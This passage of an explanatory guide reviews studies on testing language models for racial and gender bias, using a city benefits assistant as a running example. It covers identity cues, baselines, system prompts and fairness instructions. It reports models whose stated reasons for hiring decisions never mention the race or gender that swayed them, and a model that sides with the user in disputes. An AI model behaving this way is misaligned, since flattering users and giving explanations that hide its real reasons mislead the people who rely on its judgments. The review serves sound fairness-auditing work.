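The method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. But 100 cases are too few to rule out a small effect, especially on the question about tests and specialists, where the smaller model answered "yes" 99% of the time. The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence that these models were especially sensitive to gender, but gender may still have affected their answers.

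The reanalysis of Q-Pain is harder to interpret. The creators of this dataset of 50 cases about pain treatment used it in 2021 to show racial disparities in early language models. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on one of those models, GPT-2 Large, and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups of patients. In four of the five, a paraphrase of the same size also significantly shifted the model's probability of refusing treatment. That casts doubt on the original finding, but a model can be sensitive to both wording and race. The signed regression, a more direct test, showed no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients relative to the paraphrases in GPT-2 or in two newer Qwen models.

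A third reanalysis, of DiscrimEval (Tamkin et al., 2023), shows the risk of ignoring the direction of changes. The dataset contains 70 yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 demographic contrasts changed the output significantly more than a paraphrase did, but these tests compared only the size of the changes, so they don't show whether race pushed the decisions in a consistent direction.

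The clearest bias appeared when the researchers gave 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses to Qwen3-32B and asked which profession each person had. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. If the two professions had started out equally likely, that would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Chance alone would almost never produce such a consistent gap across so many biographies.

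Yet the gender swap flipped the model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The model's confidence in most professions was so high that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed its choice. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess in Qwen3-8B's flip rate was no longer significant, but the effect in the regression was still strong. This bias would make little practical difference in clear cases, but it could matter for people whose biographies the model classifies with low confidence.

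### Are repeated runs a strict enough control?

Many studies compare their results only with repeated runs. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on grading call-centre workers, a matter of third-person fairness. The models read transcripts and answered questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" The researchers edited 3,000 real transcripts to change details such as the worker's gender, ethnicity, politeness or past performance.

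Averaged over all the edits, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Notes from earlier coaching, such as "needs more empathy", had the largest effect and flipped 16.4% of verdicts on average. Changing the worker's gender flipped 6.8%. Changing the name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0%, or 9.7% when combined with cultural or linguistic markers, such as a few Spanish words.

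Repeated runs changed far fewer verdicts: 1.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet and none for Llama 3.2 3B. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the models respond systematically to the edits. The figures support that, but they don't establish that the models respond to gender or ethnicity, because repeated runs involve no edit at all. If a model always gave the same verdict on the same input, this comparison would count every flip caused by a change of wording as unfairness.

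The study contains a rough substitute for a rewording baseline. Changing the worker's politeness, formality or directness flipped between 6.9% and 7.6% of verdicts, slightly more than changing the gender or name did. The comparison is imperfect because the style edits probably changed more words and some of the questions may concern tone. Still, it gives little reason to think that names had an effect beyond that of rewording. The study's main measures also don't record the direction of a change, so they can't show which workers got worse grades.

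Yang and colleagues tested how much stricter a paraphrase baseline is than a baseline of repeated runs. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model in MedPerturb, 14 showed changes larger than the noise from repeated runs. Twelve of those 14, including two gender swaps on the larger Llama model, did not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2. Even so, repeated runs alone are too weak a control for a claim about gender or race.

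A small rewording baseline need not take much work. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) changed only punctuation or a single synonym in 300 pairs of prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending, and about 5% of decisions flipped. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% on average across 11 models, well within that noise, while changing the credentials of the person quoted in an investment case flipped 22.6%. However, one baseline for ten kinds of decision is crude, and even when few decisions flip, the flips could consistently favor one group.

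In a second control, they replace the same stretch of text with random words 20 times and count the cases in which the real swap changes the decision more often than the random words do. They treat a share above 55% as a sign of systematic bias. But under their formula, a case counts only if the real swap flipped the decision, so the share can never exceed the flip rate, and none of their main flip rates is close to 55%.

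### A pain audit without a rewording baseline

The same question arises for a more recent audit of pain treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations in November. It used six cases of its own and, for most configurations, the 50 cases from Q-Pain. Each patient's race and sex were either stated directly or implied by a name, and the study compared every group with white men.

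None of the study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Six remained significant after a correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. In those cases, the models rated Black patients' pain about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or offered them opioids about 10 percentage points more often.

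The audit measured noise by repeating runs with different seeds, the numbers that set a model's random choices, so a fair test of changing the patient's identity must also use different seeds. When the prompt stated race and sex, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.9% of repeated runs. Its decision changed 19.3% of the time when both identity and seed differed, but only 5.7% when identity alone differed. Comparing the 5.7% with the noise baseline would make identity look unimportant. Across the Q-Pain results, decisions changed more often when both identity and seed differed than when only the seed did, by a median of half a percentage point.

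Young and Matthews used one prompt wording and no rewording baseline. A baseline would probably not have turned their null results into evidence of bias, since it usually makes a group effect harder to establish, but it might have shown that the results depend on that one prompt. The six differences in favour of Black patients are more open to doubt, because a change in wording could explain them. One of the six has some support from a second cue. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher when the prompt stated their race and 0.14 points higher when only the name suggested it, although the second result was not significant after correction.

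The audit includes one useful check on wording, because its own six cases used two names for each group. Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but nearly all of that difference came from one white man's name, Greg Baker. The other groups scored 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker, while the gap with Todd Walsh was 0.01. If Greg Baker had been the only reference, the result would have looked like a bias against white men.

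The evidence that differences between groups are small is strongest for pain ratings. On the Q-Pain cases, the audit could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point, which is too small to matter much in treatment, in 237 of 238 comparisons. For how often the models offered an opioid, it could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in only 170 of 238.

Decisions about controlled substances may be unusually noisy. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 study by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 2.2% of repeated pairs for decisions about intensive care, but in 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled substances. A 5% flip rate would therefore stand out for the intensive care decisions but mean very little for the controlled substance decisions.

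## Does it matter how the test signals who the user is?

The tester in the benefits example signalled each resident's group with a name in the account profile. They could instead have rewritten the questions in a dialect, added an earlier conversation before them, or told the model that the resident was Somali. Researchers often pick one of these identity cues and describe what they find as the effect of race or gender, which assumes that another cue would have produced much the same result.

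*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. Each prompt asked, in the first person, whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer didn't depend on the user's race or gender. The researchers added cues that the user was Black or white, male or female, in an American setting. They tested GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The choice of cue changed the size of the gap between groups and sometimes its direction.

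### What does each cue carry?

Many applications know the user's name. ChatGPT had stored notes for 65 of Dash and colleagues' participants, and the notes for 63% of them included names. But a name can also suggest religion, age and class. Tonneau and colleagues used three American name lists. One includes Abdul, Mohammad and Omar among its Black men, another includes Avrohom and Yitzchok among its white men, and the third includes old-fashioned names such as Minnie and Mattie among its Black women. A tester could easily mistake a reaction to religion or age for a reaction to race.

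Class is even harder to remove. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. Models recognised the race its names were meant to signal almost every time, but their impression of the person's social status also varied with race. The researchers therefore treat any gap as a response to everything the name suggests, not to race alone.

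Testers can check how people interpret the names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did in Chicago. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), the paper behind the DiscrimEval dataset, did this with 198 filled-in prompts, and the raters mostly recognised the intended race and gender. A model may associate the same names with different groups, so testers should check the model's associations too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of pitches by start-up founders, used 36 names that GPT-4o generated, intended to match a language model's own associations. The paper acknowledges that the names were not validated with human raters or prediction software. Other models may have different associations from GPT-4o.

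A dialect is part of the user's own message, so it appears in ordinary chatbot use. It signals region, class and informality as well as ethnicity. Most American tests use African American English, which not all Black Americans speak and some other people do. Rewriting a question in a dialect can also change more than the grammar. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate their prompts, and a native speaker checked all 546 building blocks and corrected two, but some cities still acquired nicknames, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago. The comparison is also uneven, because standard English doesn't mark a writer as white the way a name can.

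From the second message onwards, the model can also draw on the earlier conversation, which is why *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* treats real conversations as the most realistic cue. A conversation also adds its own topic, tone and reading level to the test. Including conversations made the prompts in Tonneau and colleagues' study four to seven times as long.

A long chat history can reveal a lot about a user. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Llama 3.3 70B could infer country and gender fairly well even after the researchers removed messages in which users described themselves. It relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that technical questions come from men, and misclassified half of the women as men. An assistant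 that favoured men might therefore also favour a female engineer it mistook for a man, and a comparison based on users' real gender would understate the bias.

People rarely tell a chatbot their race, but they do state other facts that seem relevant. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, found that users regularly gave their age, gender and occupation when they asked about health or fitness. Explicit facts can also come from memory; in Dash and colleagues' study, 57% of the participants with stored notes had some about their social identity. An explicit statement carries less unrelated information than the other cues, but the model may respond as if the user had asked for a tailored answer.

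Tonneau and colleagues compared how strongly the cues signal race by asking the models to guess each user's race as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often the models guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99% | 99% | 65% |
| First name (three lists) | 9–36% | 5–11% | 0% |
| African American English | 10% | 15% | 0% |
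| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.2% | 0.1–1.7% | 0% |

The low figures for names contrast with the near-perfect recognition in *AgentFairBench*, perhaps because that test also used surnames. But a model can react to a cue without guessing the user's race. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from African American English, yet it recommended 8% lower salaries when users wrote in it.

### Do different cues give the same result?

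For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how much a cue changed the model's answer compared with its answer without any cue. They then checked whether two cues changed the answers to the same questions in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two patterns of change matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
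| Same race, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

The lists of names were interchangeable, even though they had few names in common. Names and explicit labels affected mostly the same questions, while dialect often affected different ones. Changing the type of cue altered which questions were affected much more than changing the user's race did.

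The models could have treated Black and white users differently even with a correlation of 0.98. Names and labels reached the model in a memory note, and the note itself may have caused much of the shift for both groups. Correlation also ignores constant gaps, so it would still be 1 if a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to every Black user.

The researchers measured such gaps by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, this ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, depending on the cue. If the model told 30% of white users that the law was on their side, it would tell 28.8% of Black users the same under the cue with the lowest ratio and 30.7% under the cue with the highest. A tester would therefore report a small bias against Black users with the first cue and a small bias in their favour with the second.

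The study covered nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. Some of these reversals are slight. For Llama 3.1's legal advice, the ratios ranged from 0.950 to 1.000, so the disadvantage for Black users was 5% with one cue and practically zero with another.

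Tonneau and colleagues also counted how often a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about whether a gap existed and which group it favoured. This happened in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Dialect and earlier conversations disagreed most often, and names rarely did. But this count favoured names, because each of the three name lists counted as a separate cue in the majority. Part of the dialect effect may also come from rewording alone, which a paraphrase baseline would measure.

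*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compared six cues on seven models, all older than GPT-5.2. The correlations between its cues were much higher, at 0.91 to 0.96, but they measure agreement between the answers themselves, not between the changes that each cue caused. A question with an obvious answer gets that answer under any cue, so these correlations can be high even if the cues cause different changes.

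The gaps between groups varied far more. The researchers made 24 comparisons with each cue, covering age, gender and race on eight tasks. They found a significant gap in only one comparison when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a real conversation, and in 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message. On two tasks, judging who was at fault in personal disputes and writing about political issues, the gap between Black and white users ran in opposite directions for conversations and explicit statements.

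A test that relies on explicit statements may therefore exaggerate the differences that most users would experience. The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because the study used only five people per group and its statistical test counted every reply as a separate observation. A gap between groups could just reflect what the five people in each had talked about.

The cue doesn't always change the conclusion. Young and Matthews predicted that names would reveal a racial bias in pain treatment that explicit labels had hidden. They found no reliable sign of such a bias with either cue, although their first experiment could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

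### When the topic stands in for the group

A much larger set of conversations shows how topic can create a gap between groups. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added the same questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to each of more than 34,000 real conversations. Where groups differed significantly, the average gap between the two most distinct groups was $360 in recommended salary and between 0.75 and 2.5 percentage points on the other subjects. But the recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between conversations.

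The topic predicted these differences better than the user's group did. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and conversations about job hunting led to lower ones. When two users had discussed different topics, Gemma 3's recommendations to them differed by an average of $1,678 if the users were from the same group and $1,681 if they were from different groups. The models probably weren't inferring who the users were. From a single conversation, even Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, could predict only two of seven user attributes more accurately than always guessing the largest group would.

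However, some groups discuss certain topics more than others do. Younger people talked more about job hunting, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Conversations about immigration policy made the models less likely to say that a user qualified for benefits. If Somali residents asked the city's assistant about immigration more often than other residents, they might get less encouraging answers about benefits, even if nothing indicated to the model that they were Somali. A test that gave both groups the same earlier conversations would not detect this gap.

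### Does dialect still reveal prejudice that labels hide?

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that models could respond very differently when race was named than when dialect suggested it. The researchers showed 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard English, and asked about the people who wrote them. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were asked directly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant". When only the dialect suggested the writer's race, the strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy".

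The same contrast between dialects affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted these speakers in 68.7% of cases, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback on its answers. GPT-3.5 expressed more favourable stereotypes about African Americans when asked directly, but its stereotypes about the dialect had not clearly improved.

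Newer models still show this contrast in hiring. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They judged people with Black names hireable 3 percentage points more often than people with white names, but judged writers of African American English hireable 31 points less often than writers of the same text in standard English. The direction of each difference was the same in all 19 models. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against the bias that auditors can see most easily. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the names appeared in biographies, while the dialect test used 15 short self-introductions.

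Two other studies seem to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but the labels in those studies named a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues' label named a racial group. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that telling Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 which dialect a tweet was in made the bias worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), which tested GPT-5 Mini among other models, found that models associated people more strongly with being uneducated when the prompt called them dialect speakers. The results may differ because developers trained models to avoid insulting Black people without giving them similar training about dialects.

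The effect of dialect also depends on the outcome. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that stating a Black identity and writing in a dialect moved refusals in opposite directions. Most of these dialect studies tested third-person fairness by asking a model to judge a writer. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, where users asked for advice, dialect changed average outcomes by at most about 8%. A model that would reject a job applicant for writing in dialect may still give that person almost the same advice as anyone else.

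### Is there a single "effect of race" to measure?

Tonneau and colleagues argue that models respond to particular names, grammatical forms and topics, and that a gap between groups appears when one group uses these more often than another. OLMo 2's response to dialect and the effects of topic support this view.

However, a model's guess about the user's race may sometimes affect its answer. Llama 3.1 recommended medical care about 5 percentage points more often when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed white, even after the researchers adjusted for reading level and the race that the cue was meant to suggest. But some other feature of the text may have influenced both the guess and the advice.

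If the effect varies by cue, the tester should name the cue in the conclusion. The benefits test could support the claim that Somali names in the account profile raised the refusal rate by 5 points, but not the claim that the assistant is biased against Somalis. The tester should also try several cues and report each result separately, because an average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

The next step is to separate the traits that each cue signals, for instance by choosing English and Somali names that suggest a similar age and class. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) does this more systematically for writing style. Two language models each rewrote real consumer complaints in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. A tester can then estimate the effect of social status while holding the type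 of place constant. But the styles are language models' imitations of how such people write, so someone should compare them with real messages.

On a second reading, each cue exposes the people who give it to a real risk of worse treatment. A resident who writes in dialect can't leave out the hints of class and region that come with it. If she gets worse advice, she is harmed whether the model was reacting to her grammar or her ethnicity. Hofmann and colleagues similarly note that matching the meaning of two texts isolates the dialect, but speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things, so a matched test may underestimate the harm they face.

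On this reading, the tester first checks the application's records to see which cues reach the model and how many residents give them. If the city's software never passes on the resident's name, the tester learns little about the service by varying names. If residents often write in non-standard English, the test should include their real messages, with their permission.

Suppose a Somali name raises the refusal rate by 1 percentage point and non-standard English raises it by another 6. If the model sees every Somali resident's name but only 20% of these residents write non-standard English, the average increase is 1 + 0.2 × 6, or 2.2 points. A test that varies only the name would find an increase of 1 point. One Somali resident in five faces an increase of 7 points, which neither figure shows, so the tester should report that group separately. The tester should also try both cues together,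 since their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

The city can use the second reading to choose its cues and the first to choose a remedy. In this example, hiding names from the model would remove 1 point of the increase, but residents who write non-standard English would still face the other 6 points.

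## Can a system prompt add bias, and can it remove it?

In the running example, the city's assistant refused 8% of benefits questions under English names and 13% under Somali names. Hiding the names might close that gap, but the names may affect refusals only because of something in the system prompt. The tester can check this by asking the same questions with and without the prompt.

### How a prompt can create a gap

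The simplest way a system prompt can add bias is by telling the model the user's group. The city's software might add a line such as "Resident: Amina Warsame. Preferred language: Somali." The model may not use this line, so it doesn't always lead to a gap between groups.

An instruction to tailor answers encourages the model to use information about a user's background. "Adapt your answer to the resident's background" might usefully lead the assistant to mention disability payments to a wheelchair user. But because the instruction doesn't specify which differences are appropriate, the model might also give a vaguer answer to a resident with a Somali name who writes fluent English.

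A prompt can also give the model a persona. If the city writes "You are a careful fraud investigator", the assistant may become more suspicious of everyone, and of some groups more than others. Models sometimes confuse a persona, which describes the model, with an audience prompt, which describes the user.

Finally, the city's rule about residents whose right to live in the country is unclear mentions no group, but it could still create a gap in two ways. Immigrants may mention their status more often, or the model may treat a Somali name as a sign that the status is unclear. A test that changes only the name can detect the second effect but not the first.

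### Testing with and without the prompt

To measure the prompt's effect, the tester asks every question four times, under each of the two names with and without the city's instructions. The refusal rates might look like this.

| | English name | Somali name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the city's instructions** | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
| **With the city's instructions** | 8% | 13% | 5 points |

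The instructions add 4 points to the gap:

(13 − 8) − (9 − 8) = 4

The tester needs all four rates. Suppose the instructions had also raised refusals under English names from 8% to 11%. The rate under Somali names would still have risen by 4 points, but the gap would have grown by only 1 point, because the instructions made the assistant more cautious with everyone.

The 4-point estimate is less certain than either gap because it includes the errors of both. Suppose the assistant, without the instructions, refused 20 of the 400 questions only under the Somali name and 16 only under the English one. If the errors in the two gaps are independent, the 95% interval for the added gap runs from −0.2 to 8.2 points, so the tester can't quite rule out that the instructions add nothing. The tester would need about 920 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an added gap of 4 points, compared with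 310 for the 5-point gap found with the instructions.

If the system prompt contains the resident's name, the tester should keep the line with the name and replace everything else with something neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant." If the tester deleted the whole prompt, the gap might disappear because the model no longer sees the name, even if the instructions didn't cause the gap. The developer's own instructions may still be present after the replacement, so the remaining 1-point gap could come from them, the model or a filter.

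### Finding the responsible instruction

If the prompt adds to the gap, the tester can remove each instruction in turn, keeping the others in place, and repeat the whole comparison each time. Suppose the gap falls from 5 points to 2 without the rule about unclear residence but stays near 5 when any other instruction is missing. That rule is then the most likely cause. But with 400 questions, the 3-point change is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the tester should repeat the comparison with more questions before concluding that the rule is responsible. Replacing the rule with a harmless sentence of similar length also helps, by providing a baseline for the change of wording.

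This method can miss instructions that have the same effect. Suppose the prompt also contains the line "If you are not sure that a resident qualifies, refer them to the office." Either line alone might lead the model to turn Somali residents away, so removing only one would leave the gap unchanged, and the tester might wrongly conclude that neither line causes it. To catch this, the tester can also start from the neutral prompt and add one instruction at a time. Two instructions might cause a gap only when used together, so the tester should also try likely pairs.

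After the city rewrites the rule, the tester has to run the comparison again, because the new wording could have its own effects. If the city changes several rules at once, a better result won't show which change helped.

### Does it matter where the model learns the user's group?

In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues compared naming the user's group in the system prompt with naming it in the user's own message. They used 50 descriptions, such as Muslim, socialist, union leader and person with a chronic condition, most of them from categories of sensitive data in European privacy law. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In some versions, hints about the user's tastes, habits and values replaced the explicit label.

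In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for a user from each of the 50 groups. A classifier then scored how negative every description was. For each described group j, the researchers calculated

B = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j)

where s(i, j) is the negativity of the description written for a user from group i, and the maximum and minimum are over all 50 kinds of user. If everyone received an equally negative description of centrists, B for centrists would be zero. The researchers averaged B over the described groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. The table shows the results for explicit labels.

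| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

In five of the six models, descriptions varied more with the user's group when the system prompt named that group. When hints replaced the group label, the differences were smaller for the Claude and Gemini models, and the difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B became negative (−0.041).

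When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. Both users received much the same neutral description when they stated their identity in their own messages. Some models also wrote as if they shared the user's identity. One reply began, "As someone living with a chronic condition", although the prompt had said that the user had the condition.

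In the second experiment, the models were asked to rank four anonymous cases in each of 40 scenarios about scarce resources, such as loans, places in an evacuation and housing vouchers. In the organ transplant scenario, case A was the most urgent, B was the best match, C had waited longest and D would have the least support after surgery. The user's group was irrelevant to the ranking.

The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of cases are in the same order in both. Four cases form six pairs, so if there are no ties,

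τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, B, C, D when the user was described as Black in the user's message, and A, C, B, D when the description was in the system prompt. Only one of the six pairs, B and C, changed order, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. In the second response, the model also explained its ranking in an imitation of African American English that began, "A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants". A Black user could reasonably find that demeaning, whatever the ranking.

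In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, an explicit label moved the rankings further from those for an unidentified user when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. In the larger models, hints moved the rankings further when they were in the user's message.

### Was the cause the position or the instruction?

Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to the position of the information, but the two versions also gave different instructions. In one, the system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". In the other, the user's message was "I am" followed by the group, and the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." When Claude criticised centrists to a socialist, it may have been following the instruction to tailor its answer.

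Separating these explanations would take two conditions the paper doesn't include, one with only the label in the system prompt and one with both the label and the tailoring instruction in the user's message. If the slant appeared whenever the tailoring instruction was present, in either the system prompt or the user's message, position would matter little. Larger models showed larger differences, which fits either explanation because those models may follow any instruction more closely.

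The max-minus-min measure also has the weakness that it increases with noise. If 50 scores are drawn from the same normal distribution, the highest and lowest will typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 0.05, B would average about 0.22 even if the user's group had no effect. Subtracting one condition from the other removes this inflation only if both are equally noisy. If the standard deviation were 0.05 for user messages and 0.10 for system prompts, noise alone would produce a difference of about 0.22, close to the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

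The researchers set the temperature to zero, but they report no runs with reworded prompts to show how much small changes in wording affected the scores. Still, noise can't explain everything, because under the system prompts the user's group affected the tone of descriptions across many of the groups described, and the two attacks on centrists clearly match the politics of their intended readers.

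The ranking results are weaker evidence because a harmless rewording might also make two cases swap places, and the study has no baseline for how often that happens. The cases were also anonymous, so a different order doesn't mean that any group received less. The paper is therefore better evidence that a prompt can slant a model's writing than that it can deprive a group of resources.

Newer models have replaced all six, so the sizes of the differences may be out of date. But a deployer could easily write an instruction like the one in the study. If the city wants to tell its assistant to adapt to residents' backgrounds, it should test that instruction separately from the line that gives the resident's name.

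### Do fairness instructions work?

If one line in a prompt can add bias, another might remove it. In 2023, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* found that telling a model not to discriminate worked well for short, invented decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work in prompts more like those an employer would use.

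The researchers took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four fairness instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to three paragraphs on equal opportunity. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

When the prompt contained little else, the gaps between Black and white candidates were about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models. The researchers then added the name of a real employer, Meta, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also came to favour women over men, generally by a smaller margin.

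When the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page, the gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same size, so those passages probably don't explain the result.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer eliminated the racial gap in the commercial models. The gap returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. (For that test they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.) A deployer who tested only the reasoning prompt could have concluded that the gap was gone, then brought it back by adding an ordinary hiring rule.

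Part of the increase may be due to arithmetic, because there is less room for a gap when a model accepts nearly everyone. Mistral accepted about 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. A shift in log-odds that produces a 2-point gap at 87% would produce a gap of about 4 points at 40%, which could explain some of the rise to 11 points, but not most of it. Similarly, if the questions in the city's test are so easy that the assistant answers almost all of them, the test may miss a bias that appears with harder questions.

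These results show that a fairness instruction's success in a simple test is poor evidence that it will work in a longer prompt. The instructions may still have helped, since the realistic prompts all contained one and the gaps might have been larger without it. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also tried explicit fairness instructions in their study of call-centre grading and found only modest improvements in consistency.

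As with the judge model that favoured educated authors, the explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either. In one pair with identical résumés, the model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because the skills from her military career were transferable, but rejected Todd Baker partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

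### Can a model ignore what it knows?

A fairness instruction is meant to make a model decide as if it lacked certain information. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this by comparing a model's answers under such an instruction with its answers when the information was actually missing.

The researchers used 65 yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and promotions. Each had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither and used "they". They tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the log-odds of "yes", where 0 means an even chance. The table shows the average absolute difference between the answers to the full and blinded versions.

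| Instruction with the full version | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only the redacted copy that follows | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the gaps between groups. Both models still favoured Black people when told not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know either. With the redacted copy, neither race nor gender significantly predicted the answers. But every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Some made the models more likely to say "yes" overall, which can change the outcome for everybody even if the gap between groups stays small.

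An instruction can also reverse a bias. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 in log-odds. With an added instruction to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

The distances in the table probably exaggerate the practical harm. If the log-odds of "yes" rise from 4 to 7.85, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.96%. The blinded baseline was also a single prompt for each decision, so part of the distance may come from adding any instruction. A fairer comparison would add the same instruction to the blinded version. Still, the study shows that the instructions did not reliably remove all the group gaps and that they had side effects, which a tester who measured only the gaps would miss.

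The same paper found a clearer case of overcorrection when users asked GPT-4.1 to settle a dispute. The researchers presented both sides of 60 disputes and changed only which side belonged to the user. The model favoured the user's side by an average of 9.34 in log-odds. When the researchers told it not to favour the user, it favoured the other side by 5.94.

### Removing the information instead

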